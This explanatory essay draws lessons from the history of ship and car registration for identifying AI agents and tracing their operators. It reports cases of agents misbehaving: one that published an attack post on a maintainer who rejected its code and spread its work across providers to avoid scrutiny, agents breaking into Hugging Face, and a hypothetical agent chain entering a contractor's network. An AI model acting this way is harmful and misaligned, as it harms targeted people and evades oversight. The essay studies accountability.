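# Lessons from the registration of cars, aircraft and ships for identifying AI agents

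## What a registration number does, and why AI agents raise the question

A registration number is an identifier, meaning a number or string that refers to only one thing. An authority records it beside the name of a responsible person. Cars, ships, aircraft and many drones carry one. Since 2024, researchers have proposed something similar for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own, such as buying, posting or writing code. Governments began to take up the idea in 2026. Supporters often compare the proposed identifier to a licence plate.

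A number plate helps the police trace a driver who leaves the scene of a crash. Suppose a driver in Britain knocks down a cyclist and drives off. This is an offence under section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, *Duty of driver to stop, report accident and give information or documents*, but the law does little for the cyclist if nobody can identify the driver. If a bystander has read the plate, the police can look up the number in the vehicle register, which the law allows the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) to share with them, and get the name and address of the registered keeper.

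The keeper may not have been the driver, and the register does not record who was driving. Section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* therefore requires the keeper to tell the police who the driver was when they ask, normally within 28 days of a written notice. A keeper who fails to do so commits an offence, but has a defence if they did not know and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. A company must also show that it kept no record of its drivers and that keeping none was reasonable, so a firm with a fleet of vans has good reason to keep a log.

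The cyclist can use the register too. Anybody who shows "reasonable cause" may ask for a keeper's details. The first example on the government's page *Request information about a vehicle or its registered keeper from DVLA* is finding out who was responsible for an accident. According to DVLA's *Giving people information from our vehicle record* (2024), a private individual sends in a form, £2.50, the registration number, the place of the incident and evidence such as a photograph of the damage. DVLA does not need the keeper's consent to release the details.

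### The five parts of an enforceable identifier

The bystander could learn nothing about the driver from the characters on the plate alone. Their usefulness depended on five other things.

1. **The identifier is unique.** If two cars shared a number, the register would return two keepers and the police would have to find some other way to choose between them.
2. **A binding ties it to the thing.** A binding is whatever connects an identifier to the thing it names, from a number stamped into a chassis to a digital signature (a code made with a secret key, which anyone can check with the matching public key). A plate held on by two screws is a fairly weak one.
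3. **A register links it to someone liable.** The register is the record that leads from the identifier to an owner or other responsible person. That person need not be the culprit. The keeper in the hit-and-run has to answer by naming the driver.
4. **Somebody can read it when it matters.** Under section 43 of the *Vehicle Excise and Registration Act 1994*, a plate that is obscured, or that has become hard to make out, is an offence in itself.
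5. **Its absence brings refusal or a penalty.** Section 42 of the same Act sets a fine for a vehicle with no mark fixed to it. Elsewhere a checkpoint does the job: a place or service, such as a port, an airport or a bank, that can refuse anything without a valid identifier.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. If a thief moves a plate to another car, the plate is still unique, legible and registered, but it leads the police to the wrong address. If the register is out of date, even a perfect plate leads them to a house that the keeper left years ago. The penalty for having no plate is easy to overlook but important, because the driver most likely to flee an accident is also the most likely to leave the plate off if there is no penalty.

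### Who stands behind an AI agent

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for people who run public services and established businesses, describes an agent as software "you give a job to in plain English", which then finds, books, buys or appeals on the user's behalf. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also lists sending emails and running code among the tasks agents do. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, a company that handles a great deal of web traffic, which attributed more than half of internet traffic to machines of all kinds and found that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%.

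When a woman asks a travel assistant to find her a hotel, she is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that runs the assistant for its users is the deployer. Her session with the assistant is an instance, one running copy of the system. Self-hosted agents have no deployer because their users run them on computers they own or rent.

The instance matters because two sessions of the same assistant can behave quite differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives three causes: the users' instructions differ, an attacker has hijacked one session, or one of them has malfunctioned. An investigator who knows only the product's name can't tell which session was involved, just as knowing that a car was a blue Ford doesn't identify the car.

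Websites mostly cannot be sure of even that much. An agent can put its product's name in a request, but, as Chan and colleagues point out, any attacker can type the same name. The access codes that services issue for automated requests usually identify a user or a device, and only at the service that issued them. Inside companies, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and research, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, 45.6% run them on shared access keys, and the rest let them use the credentials of human staff. An employer that relies on shared keys or staff credentials may struggle to work out which of its own agents did something, let alone someone else's.

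In February 2026, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub offered a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. Willison (2026) judged that the account ran on OpenClaw, software people use to run their own AI agents. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite. At the time of that article, the agent was still active and nobody had claimed it.

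The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. According to the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of posts on The Shamblog, the agent used models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything it did, and it ran for six days after the attack. In terms of the five parts, the agent had an account name that was unique on GitHub and that everyone could read. But Shambaugh had no register that linked the name to a person, and because the agent was self-hosted, he had no deployer to write to either. He later called for rules on "AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability", arguing that self-policing by the big AI laboratories will not reach open models on people's own computers.

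Agents that belong to a large company are easier to trace. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues worry that future harm could come from a malicious operator who covers their tracks, or from an agent with no principal that runs on poorly monitored computers. They write that the people such agents harm "have no recourse".

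Even without malice, a long enough chain of agents can have the same result. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a hypothetical case set in 2030, in which a householder lets an assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which call on another company's model and a cluster of cheap open-source agents, and those in turn consult an outside network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, the assistants all report that they kept within the householder's instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

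The same article, *How to Count AIs*, calls the task here "thin" identification, which means tying each AI action to a human principal. It also argues that everyone who uses agents, including careful people, would on balance prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace back to them. That probably overstates the matter for a company that depends on its reputation. It seems about right for an individual with a self-hosted agent, for whom a new instance costs far less than a false passport.

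Finding the principal does not settle what the principal owes. *AI Identity* found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026. It also found that the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. Hadfield and colleagues are less concerned, because the ordinary law of negligence, property and companies already covers a good deal. The British number plate suggests that the two problems can be handled separately. Section 172 gives the police somebody to question without deciding who pays for the cyclist's leg, and that is useful however liability law develops.

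### The comparison and the doubt it meets

The licence-plate comparison comes from Hadfield and colleagues, who propose a pseudonymous identifier that hides the responsible person from the public but lets the register trace them. Chan and colleagues prefer a comparison with aircraft, where a tail number leads to a particular plane's record of incidents and maintenance. Estonia has announced that it will give agents personal ID numbers, as Stan (2026) reported in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*. The case for all of these rests on a likeness between agents and cars, because both act among strangers, in large numbers, on behalf of people whom an injured party cannot see. A registered number would let the injured party reach those people without making everyone's name public. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, emphasises registration because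 it adds a legal person who answers for the agent, while an identifier alone establishes only that some agent was involved.

The objection is that a car, unlike software, is a physical object. It is in one place at a time, it is expensive to copy, and it has to use roads where the police can stop it. Software can be in a thousand places at once, and its user can copy it in seconds, rename it by editing a line of text and restart it on a rented computer in another country. Arbel and colleagues write that AIs "lack bodies" and can copy, split, merge and swarm; a single conversation may run on chips spread around the world. Hadfield and colleagues accept this point and require an identifier to work both for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds and for one that exists for 20 years.

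Engineers have not yet agreed on what an AI agent's registration number would identify. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it, a distinction that existing standards have often blurred. If an agent creates a subagent to do part of a job, it is unclear which of the two a website needs to know about.

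These difficulties affect some of the five parts more than others. Uniqueness is easy, since a computer can generate a random string that nobody else will. Binding is much harder, because whoever copies an agent may copy its identifier too. Noticing a missing identifier could be harder still. Anyone can see that a car has no plate, but some agents work inside the customer's own browser, and Loosemore warns that a service may be unable to tell them from the customer. His rule for agents that declare themselves is "No signature, no entry." For the rest, he instead relies on limiting the action, with spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything serious.

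The objection that agents could move abroad may be the weakest. Ships also change their names and flags, but they still have to come into port. *How to Count AIs* makes a similar argument about companies run by algorithms, which might move to whichever country regulates least. It argues that governments can impose their rules at chokepoints such as access to American markets and computing power. An agent that spends money has to deal with a bank or payment company somewhere. An agent that only publishes an insulting blog post needs very little from anybody, so a checkpoint would have been harder to place in front of Shambaugh's attacker than in front of a thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

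### Registration, licensing and certification

Arguments about agent identifiers often run together three things that the law of the road keeps apart.

| | Question | For a car | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which one is this, and who answers for it? | Number plate and vehicle register | An identifier that leads to a principal or deployer |
| Licensing | May this person or firm do this? | Driving licence | Permission for a firm to deploy agents in, say, medicine |
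| Certification | Is it safe enough? | Roadworthiness test (in Britain, the MOT) | An auditor's finding about how the agent behaves |

DVLA keeps driver records separate from vehicle records. Under its guidance, people requesting their driver record give a date of birth and may ask for medical information about their fitness to drive, while those requesting their vehicle record give a registration number. A car can be registered even if its brakes are bad and its driver is unlicensed, and its plate can still be used to trace the keeper.

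Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* shows how easily the three merge. Bovell proposes that an airline check an agent's licence before selling it a ticket, that an agent lose its licence if its user commits fraud, and that companies tie their higher-risk agents to a corporate licence so that somebody is accountable for them. Making somebody accountable is the role of registration, while the power to revoke belongs to licensing. A legislature could adopt either one without the other, and the two would need different offices and different evidence.

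The service receiving a request also learns different things from each. Knowing which software is making the request reveals, in Flanagan's phrase, "remarkably little about whether it should be allowed" to make it. Conversely, a hotel can confirm that an agent has authority to book a room without learning whose authority it is.

Licensing and certification do, however, rely on registration. If a regulator licenses firms to run agents in finance, customers have to be able to connect the agent they are dealing with to a licensed firm, and the regulator has to be able to trace unlicensed agents to whoever made them. *How to Count AIs* therefore treats identification as a precondition of any such scheme. Certification also needs identifiers in an example from Chan and colleagues, where an auditor checks an agent's history for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has planted to hijack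 it) and attaches a certificate to the agent's identifier. The auditor could instead send the certificate directly to the person who asked for it, but that person would still need some identifier to know that the certificate belonged to this agent and not to another copy of it.

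## 1696 to 1958: ships are registered for trade, tax and insurance

In the 1690s, English officials in the American colonies saw forged cargo papers, and foreign ships were passing under English names. Parliament responded by creating a register of ships.

The register was meant to enforce trade and tax laws, not to help strangers injured by ships. The Navigation Acts, a series of laws that began in 1651, reserved England's colonial trade for its own ships. They also protected revenue by requiring merchants to land colonial tobacco and sugar in England and pay duty before unloading them in Scotland or Ireland. A captain therefore had to prove that his ship had a right to carry its cargo.

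The 1696 *Act for preventing Frauds and regulating Abuses in the Plantation Trade* (British History Online) created the register. From March 1698, with a few exceptions such as captured ships, a vessel could carry goods to or from a colony only if it was built in England, Ireland or the colonies, belonged wholly to people from those places, and sailed with a master and three quarters of the crew from there too. An owner who broke the rule lost both the ship and the goods. The king, the colony's governor and whoever had informed and sued each received a third of the value, so a rival merchant could make money by knowing who really owned a ship.

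To register a ship, an owner swore an oath before the customs officers of the home port or, in a colony, before the governor. In the oath, the owner gave the ship's name, port, master, type and tonnage, the place and year of building, and the owners' names, and declared that no foreigner had any share, "directly or indirectly". The officers sealed the oath, recorded it and handed it to the master to carry, and they sent a duplicate to a general register in London. Anyone who wanted to rename the ship had to register it again and give up the old certificate.

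Registration relied entirely on the owner's word. The Act did not require an officer to inspect the ship or mark it, and a short description of an eighty-ton vessel would have fitted many others. According to instructions in the Maryland State Archives, which repeat the Act's rule on renaming, great abuses in the colonial trade were continuing despite all the laws against them.

### 1786: officers measure the ship

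Parliament extended registration well beyond the colonial trade in 1786. The new Act covered decked ships of more than fifteen tons, according to CLIP's *Records of British ships*, a guide from a project that indexes old British crew lists. The Irish Parliament passed a law with the same title a year later, and the Irish Statute Book's *Registry of Ships Act 1787* sets out the procedure in detail. According to its recitals, many foreign-built ships had been fraudulently registered, so the Act cancelled all existing certificates and made owners apply again.

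This time an officer had to go aboard with a measuring line. The certificate recorded the ship's length, breadth and depth, its decks and masts, and the kind of figurehead it had. The Act required these details so that an officer in another port could examine a ship and tell whether the certificate had been issued for it. The certificate was bound to the ship by the ship's shape, which was much harder to alter than paper. An owner who lengthened the hull, or re-rigged a sloop as a brigantine, had to register again, or the law would treat the ship as foreign.

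Owners also had to paint the ship's name and port on the stern, in white or yellow letters at least four inches high on a black background. The penalty for hiding the name, or giving an officer a different one, was £100. The Act exempted square-rigged ships in wartime, when a captain might have good reason to conceal the ship's identity.

Several other provisions protected the certificate:

- The master and owners signed a bond, of £100 to £1,000 depending on the ship's size, not to sell or lend it.
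- A surveyor who wilfully gave a false description forfeited £100 and could never hold public office again.
- A bill of sale was void unless it recited the certificate in full, so a buyer had every reason to ask for it.

The owner's fee was only between 1s 6d and 5s, so most of the cost of accuracy must have fallen on the revenue service.

The Irish Act also did not let owners choose where to register. A certificate was void unless it came from the port where the ship belonged, meaning the port it usually traded from and near which its managing owner lived. The officer who kept the register would often have known the managing owner.

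### 1854: a number for life

Under the 1786 system, each port restarted its certificate numbers at 1 every January. CLIP gives the example of a ship recorded as "Elizabeth, Bristol, 34/1841", the 34th that Bristol registered in 1841. If a Cardiff owner bought and renamed it, it might become "Margaret, Cardiff, 23/1851", and only a search through both ports' books would connect the two records.

The Merchant Shipping Act 1854 introduced the official number, which ended this confusion from 1855. It was a permanent number, meaning an identifier that stays with a vehicle through changes of owner, name or plate. The Registrar General of Shipping gave each port a batch of numbers and kept the master list. From 1857 the annual Mercantile Navy List printed the number of every British registered ship, with details of its registry and owner. The list's accuracy depended on the reports it was based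 on, and CLIP warns that a ship could stay in it for some time after sinking.

A ship's number was carved on its main beam, inside the ship, rather than displayed on the outside like a car's number plate. *The Australian Shipmaster's Guide* (Shillinglaw, 1858), a handbook that reprints much of the 1854 Act, gives the original rule that the owner had to have the ship's tonnage and the number of its certificate "deeply carved" there. By the time of the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* (Irish Statute Book), the official number itself had to be on the beam. A customs officer could check the number by going aboard, but people on shore could read only the ship's name, which other ships might share.

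Although the law required every British ship to be registered, Shillinglaw, the shipping master at Melbourne, told captains that "Registration is not compulsory", because an owner who failed to register a ship lost only the benefits of registration. Customs officers could not clear the ship to sail as British without its certificate, and could detain it if the master tried to leave anyway. Under the 1894 Act, an unregistered ship had no right to the British flag or to British protection, but it still owed every fee and fine that a British ship would owe. Fraud brought heavier penalties. If a master used another ship's certificate, a court could order the forfeiture of the vessel and give part of the proceeds to the officer who had seized it.

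This was probably more effective than a fine, which only works if somebody notices the offence and prosecutes. A merchant ship has to call at a port sooner or later, and it could not leave until the master produced the paper.

By 1849 Parliament had repealed most of the Navigation Acts, which the register was created to enforce, but officials had long since found other uses for it. A 1797 law, The Statutes Project's *Regulating the shipping of slaves in British vessels*, tied the number of enslaved people a ship could carry to its tonnage, as recorded on the certificate issued under the 1786 Act. It was easier to base a new rule on an existing, reliable record of ships than to create another record.

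### The insurers' own register

A merchant could learn from the customs register who owned a ship, but not whether it was likely to sink. Underwriters, who insured ships and cargoes, needed to know that, and in the 1760s those who did business at Lloyd's coffee house in London began to publish their own book. Lloyd's Register graded the condition of each ship's hull and equipment. Subscribers paid for the book and had a direct interest in its accuracy, because they lost money if a surveyor missed a rotten plank.

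The coverage of Lloyd's Register reflected the same interest. CLIP notes that the early volumes, which go back to 1764, list only ships insured at Lloyd's and therefore few under 100 tons. The Register later came to include many foreign vessels, which customs officers had no reason to record. In 1872 it began to print official numbers, so readers could match its entries to those in the public register.

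Listing in Lloyd's Register was voluntary, but an underwriter could charge more for a ship that was missing or poorly graded, or refuse to insure it. Shipowners cared enough about their grades to publish a rival register from about 1800 to 1833. The two registers merged in 1834, after both had nearly gone bankrupt.

Insurers' self-interest gave sailors only limited protection, because an owner who insured a rotten ship for more than it was worth might profit from losing it. Public anger at such owners, led by the campaigner Samuel Plimsoll, brought about a Royal Commission on Unseaworthy Ships in 1874. According to CLIP's summary of shipping law, 33,427 seafarers died in British vessels between 1867 and 1882, not counting fishing boats. Most of those vessels would have had an official number, but registration had never been a test of safety. Separate laws were needed to let officials stop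 unseaworthy ships and to require a load line on the hull.

### Owners choose their register

A British ship that was not registered in effect lost its British nationality, a penalty that mattered only to owners who wanted that nationality. The 1854 Act limited ownership of British ships to British subjects and to companies established under British law with their main place of business in British territory. Its drafters assumed that other people would try to register ships as British.

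In the twentieth century, many shipowners wanted to leave their home countries' registers. The law of a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, applies aboard, so changing registers could change the rules on wages, crew, safety and tax. Panama opened its register to foreign owners, and in 1922 an American company moved two liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, to the Panamanian flag so they could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia set up a similar register in 1948 with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state. By the late 1960s, Liberia had more registered tonnage than any other country.

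People call these open registries, or flags of convenience. The ships had names, papers and numbers like any others, but the government responsible for them might be thousands of miles from the owner's office, with few inspectors and a strong interest in collecting registration fees. An owner who disliked one flag state's demands could move the ship to another. A British official number did not carry over to the new flag, and ships did not get permanent numbers that stayed with them under every flag until the late twentieth century.

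The countries that were losing ships tried to deal with this by treaty. Under Article 5 of the *Convention on the High Seas* (1958), each state decides which ships may have its nationality, but there must be a "genuine link" between the ship and the country whose flag it flies. In particular, that country must exercise real authority over the ship. *The Meaning of the "Genuine Link" Requirement* (Churchill, 2000), a study for the International Transport Workers' Federation, a body of seafarers' and other transport unions, found that the treaty neither defines a genuine link nor sets any consequence for lacking one.

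The second omission mattered more. The 1956 draft by the UN's International Law Commission had made the link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. Under that wording, a port could have argued that a ship registered in Liberia but with no real connection to the country was not Liberian. The 1958 conference removed the condition. Some lawyers still argued that other countries could treat such a ship as stateless, but few governments were keen to turn away ships that carried their imports and exports.

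That left the flag states to police themselves, and Churchill found that their laws varied a great deal. Some treaty parties with merchant fleets set conditions on ownership, management and crew, some ran open registers, and others fell in between. The International Court of Justice also gave little help to opponents of open registers. In a 1960 opinion on which countries counted as the largest shipowning nations, it went by registered tonnage, which favoured Liberia and Panama, rather than by who actually owned the ships.

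Churchill argues that registration alone does not make the link between a ship and its flag state genuine, and that a state should have the means to control a ship, such as qualified surveyors, by the time it grants its flag. This seems right, and it means that a well-staffed open registry could satisfy the treaty even if every owner were foreign. However, the only sanction he finds is that a state without a genuine link may not exercise diplomatic protection for the ship. That would do little to deter an owner who chose the flag for its taxes. Protection did matter during the attacks on Gulf shipping in the 1980s, and some tankers moved to the flag of a country with a large navy.

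The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea repeated the phrase "genuine link", again without defining it. *Flags of Convenience* (1978), a law review article that cites press reports of recent tanker accidents, discussed minimum registration requirements backed by international sanctions. A United Nations (1986) convention on ship registration returned to the genuine link, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect. Registers with weak oversight remained available, and some tankers carrying sanctioned oil now fly a false flag without being on any real register.

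Four of the five parts of an enforceable identifier (uniqueness, binding, legibility and refusal in port) worked fairly well for a ship that kept its flag. The fifth, the link to someone liable, failed once owners could choose a register whose government had little ability or desire to pursue them.

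## 1893 to 1930: number plates are forced on motorists

Ship registers served customs officers, who could board a vessel in port and check it against its papers. But a pedestrian knocked down by a car needed a mark that somebody could read from the pavement as the car drove away. Between 1893 and 1903, lawmakers tried names, initials and numbers, and most settled on a number that the authorities assigned.

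### Names, initials and numbers

The Paris police made the first rule requiring number plates on cars on 14 August 1893. Their ordinance, quoted in Transportation History's *1893* (2019), required a metal plate on the left-hand side of the vehicle with the owner's name, address and authorisation number, and added that the plate "shall never be hidden". A Paris police officer had already recommended to Louis XV in 1749 that the capital register its vehicles.

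If a car displays its owner's name and address, a witness can identify the owner without a register. But few people can read an address on a fast-moving car, and anyone who reads it learns where the owner lives. These problems hardly mattered at first. An 1896 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, described nearly a thousand cars in France and few accidents or complaints in Paris. The Netherlands started the first national scheme in 1898 and numbered its vehicles from 1 upwards. A French decree of 1899 required an authorisation for each car and an examination for each driver, and set speed limits of 20 km/h in towns and 30 km/h in the country, according to France's road safety observatory (ONISR, 2019). France added number plates in 1901 and a law against hit-and-run driving in 1908.

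In the United States, cars were mostly luxuries for the rich. Streetsblog NYC's *100 Years Ago, Hit-and-Run Was a Felony in New York* puts the number of American cars at about 8,000 around 1900, a third of them supposedly owned by the New York City upper class. New York became the first state to require registration when its governor signed a law on 25 April 1901. Owners had to put their initials on the back of the car in letters at least three inches high, according to Fabry's (2016) *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates*. They supplied the letters themselves, some by nailing metal house letters to wood or leather and others by painting the initials straight onto the car.

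Motorists accepted registration because it came with a right to use the roads. Towns had been making their own rules for cars, and the New York Times reported that drivers "were not accorded equal rights with the drivers of horses". The new law stopped local authorities from banning cars, even on roads they controlled, and from setting speed limits below 8 miles an hour in cities or 15 in the country. The New York Tribune described motorists as "rejoicing" at the law.

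The initials soon failed because too many people shared them. A John Smith and a James Scott would both have displayed JS, and a constable given those letters by a witness would have had to question them both. Old Stone Fort's *Rambler License Plate*, from a museum in upstate New York, shows a leather pad with the initials JER on one side. The museum thinks the car may have belonged to John E. Roosevelt, a member of the presidential family, but it cannot be sure from three letters. The owner put the number 8553 on the other side after the state changed the law.

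New York made the change in May 1903. *New York State Registers Automobiles, Sets Speed Limits* (jeffpaine, 2013) transcribes a report from that month's Cortland Evening Standard. Each owner had 30 days to send the secretary of state a name, an address, the maker of the car and its factory number. This was an early use of makers' numbers, which later became important against theft. The secretary of state sent back a certificate with a serial number, which the owner had to display on the back of the car. The office planned to issue certificates to those who applied, without pursuing other owners, and to leave local authorities to tell owners about the law.

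### Why governments began to make the plates

New York's owners went on making their own plates until 1910. Massachusetts was the first state to issue them, in 1903. According to *Massachusetts Archive*, a collectors' history that draws on newspapers, the state had also planned to have owners make their own, but officials changed their minds that summer "for the sake of uniformity". Each car had to carry two enamel plates legible from 20 feet away. When the deadline passed on 1 September, only 2,500 of an estimated 4,000 or 5,000 vehicles were registered, although a first offence could bring a $25 fine.

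Chicago had a stronger reason to make its own plates. *American Pre-State License Plate History*, another collectors' account, describes motorists who skipped registration and paid someone to make a tag with an invented number. In 1903, the city began to hand out digits six inches tall, in a style that hardware stores did not sell. Officials still found too many fakes, so a year later they switched to complete plates. Maryland State Archives' *Motor Vehicles* reprints an early statute that punished driving with a "fictitious number" by a fine of up to $50, or jail for those who didn't pay. An owner-made plate was a weak binding because inventing a number cost no more than displaying the real one.

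The first Massachusetts plates carried no date, so police had trouble spotting cars with improper registrations. From 1908, owners had to register again and get new plates each January. Owners complained of "double taxation", since they already paid property tax on their cars. Some asked for high numbers because they believed police would find them harder to read, while others wanted low ones to show that they had been early motorists.

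Car dealers could use the same number on several cars at once, so the plate identified the firm but not the car. In 1906, the state added a letter for each vehicle. Motorcycles lost their plates after the first year, probably because the enamel broke too easily, and riders painted the numbers on their battery boxes instead. The state brought the plates back in 1915 because some riders in accidents had, according to the Lowell Sun, "been able to get away without their identity being made known".

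Counts of the vehicles on these registers are patchy, and they do not all measure the same thing:

| Place and date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New York, September 1901 | 715 applications | Fabry |
| New York, April 1902 | 1,566 registrations | Fabry |
| New York, May 1903 | more than 2,500 motorists whom the new law would affect (estimate) | jeffpaine |
| Massachusetts, November 1908 | 18,052 registrations that year | *Massachusetts Archive* |
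| New York, 1910 | more than 105,000 numbers since the owner-made system began | *American Pre-State License Plate History* |
| Massachusetts, 1915 | plate numbers up to about 80,000 | *Massachusetts Archive* |

A number also has to be unique across the whole area where the car travels. Pennsylvania at first left registration to its counties, each of which began at 1, so collectors can't tell which county an early plate came from. Some cities kept their own registers after their states had created one. In *City of Chicago v. Francis* (1914), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could not make the owner of a private car display any number besides the state's.

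### Britain trades numbers for speed

In Britain, number plates arose from an argument about the 12-mile-an-hour speed limit. On 5 May 1903, the MP John Ellis asked Walter Long, the minister responsible, to replace the fixed limit with compulsory registration and high penalties (Hansard, 1903). Long replied that he was preparing a bill.

The public mood was hostile to cars. In the Hansard report for 11 June, Cathcart Wason, the MP for Orkney and Shetland, called them "slaughtering, stinking engines of iniquity" and proposed cutting Long's salary by £100 for doing nothing, though he believed his own constituency had no cars. Sir Frederick Banbury complained that drivers who caused accidents drove off. He had heard of five men who frightened a horse nearly over a hedge with their car and drove on without helping the servant in charge of it. Long said he could not make owners number their cars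 without new legislation.

John Scott Montagu, who spoke for the motorists, did not object to numbers. The year before, he had introduced a bill "on behalf of the motoring community" that provided for identification. In exchange, he wanted an end to the 12-mile-an-hour limit. He thought it encouraged reckless driving, because a driver already breaking the law at 14 miles an hour might as well go much faster. Another MP, Seely, argued that a maximum speed tended to become the minimum.

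Several members thought this a bad bargain. Nussey, the MP for Pontefract, said it was no use recognising a car's number after it had nearly killed you, and wanted to ban cars that could go faster than 15 or 20 miles an hour. Sir Henry Meysey-Thompson worried about chauffeurs racing home in empty cars. Harwood, the MP for Bolton, proposed that every car carry an instrument to record the distance it covered each hour, for officials to inspect. The critics had a point, since a number helps to find a driver only after the harm is done, and deters only drivers who expect someone to read it.

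In August, Long gave way. A cable in *Motor Cars* (1903), from New Zealand's Hastings Standard, reported that he had consented to a speed limit "in deference" to strong feeling and had agreed to a test for drivers. Parliament raised the limit to 20 miles an hour. The test does not appear in the licensing section of the UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903*, which required councils to license any resident who was old enough, paid five shillings and was not disqualified.

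The numbering rules were much stricter. Councils of counties and large boroughs kept the registers. Each car's mark showed its number and the council that had issued it, which avoided Pennsylvania's muddle. Registration cost twenty shillings, or five for a motorcycle. Driving without a mark was an offence. So was driving with one that was hard to read, unless the driver could prove they had taken all reasonable steps to keep it clear. Forging a mark or lending one to somebody else was also an offence.

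The Act also linked the number to people. After an accident, a driver had to stop and, if asked, give the car's number and the names and addresses of the driver and the owner. If a dangerous driver refused to give a name, the owner had to tell the police anything that might help to identify that person, or commit an offence too. This was an early version of the duty British law now places on every registered keeper. The law did not end evasion. Hansard's *Motor Car Act 1903* index lists a Commons item from May 1905 on motorcyclists who altered their numbers to avoid identification.

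### Motorists go to court

American motorists challenged numbering in court, mostly arguing that the law singled them out. In *Slade v. City of Chicago* (1903), a group of motorists sued in the Illinois Circuit Court to block the city's new ordinance. They argued that Chicago had no power to pass it, that other private vehicles did not have to carry numbers, and that a car was a simple machine that any intelligent person could operate. The city submitted sworn statements that drivers commonly outran police who tried to arrest them for speeding.

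Judge Tuley refused the injunction. He reasoned that cars were "a class unto itself", faster and more dangerous than anything else on the street, and that numbers would help the police enforce the speed limit. He was also not convinced that cars were easy to operate, since he had often seen them broken down in the road.

In New York, motorists challenged the 1903 number law as "class legislation", meaning a law that favours one group over another, because it did not require dealers to register cars in stock. A lower court agreed. On appeal in *People v. MacWilliams* (1904), Judge Laughlin read the exception narrowly, so that a dealer could leave a car unregistered in the showroom but had to put a number on it before driving it on the road. He thought the number was meant to lead to the owner "and through him the operator".

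In *People v. Schneider* (1905), the Michigan Supreme Court dealt with a wider set of complaints. Detroit had fined a driver named Schneider $25 for not registering his car or putting a number on it. The city sold owners four-inch aluminium figures for $1 and required them to keep the figures in plain sight. Schneider accepted that the city could limit his speed, but denied that it could make him register. He argued that the rule was a licence, which the city had no authority to demand, and that it amounted to an unreasonable search, took his property without due process and made him a witness against himself.

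The judges replied that many cars looked exactly alike, that drivers sometimes had their faces partly covered, and that the most reckless drivers could ignore the speed limit if nobody could identify them. They said that the rule, if it was a licence at all, was not meant to raise money, since the fee covered only the cost of the figures. They also said that putting a number on the back of a car was nothing like searching someone's home. On self-incrimination, they said briefly that displaying a number does not force anyone to testify.

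The judges offered no evidence that numbers made drivers more careful. They thought it "reasonable to believe" that "fear of discovery and punishment" would have that effect, which was enough under the law of the time.

### A duty to give your name

The self-incrimination argument is weak against number plates, because owners fit them before anything has gone wrong. It is stronger against a driver's duty to stop and give a name after a crash, when the driver may already have committed a crime. In 1910 New York made it a felony, punishable by up to two years in prison, to leave the scene without giving a name.

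The New York Court of Appeals considered this in *People v. Rosenheimer* (1913). According to the indictment, Edward Rosenheimer drove into a carriage carrying two women, killed one, badly injured the other, and left without identifying himself. The lower courts held that the law violated the state constitution, under which nobody could be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself".

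Chief Judge Cullen reversed the lower courts. The statute required a driver to give only a name, an address and a licence number, not an account of the accident. Doctors already had to report deaths and druggists had to report sales of poison, even though such reports might expose a crime. He thought the statute's main purpose was to let injured people know whom to sue.

Cullen, however, rested the decision on a broader argument. He reasoned that because the legislature could ban cars from the roads altogether, it could also let people drive on condition that they gave up some of their right to silence. He did not decide whether giving a name infringed that right.

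Judge Hogan dissented, arguing that a driver's name could be the missing link in a homicide prosecution. He quoted Chief Justice Marshall, who had held at Aaron Burr's trial in 1807 that a witness need not supply even one link. Hogan also argued that if a legislature could not take away a constitutional right directly, it could not require people to give it up in order to drive. His argument seems stronger on this point, because Cullen's reasoning has no obvious limit. Cullen had to add that certain rights could not be waived, but he did not say how to tell which.

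Later courts reached Cullen's result on narrower grounds. In 1971, the New York Court of Appeals upheld the duty in *People v. Samuel* as an ordinary safety regulation whose risk of exposing a driver to prosecution was "incidental and limited". The same year, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's version in *California v. Byers*, noting that all 50 states had similar laws. Courts were less willing to accept demands for more than a name. *Comment on Recent Decisions*, a law review note, reports that one court struck down an ordinance requiring a "full report" of an accident because it compelled self-incrimination.

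### Cars from other states

A shipowner could escape a strict government by registering the ship in another country. Each US state kept its own car register, so motorists might have tried something similar, but two Supreme Court rulings prevented it.

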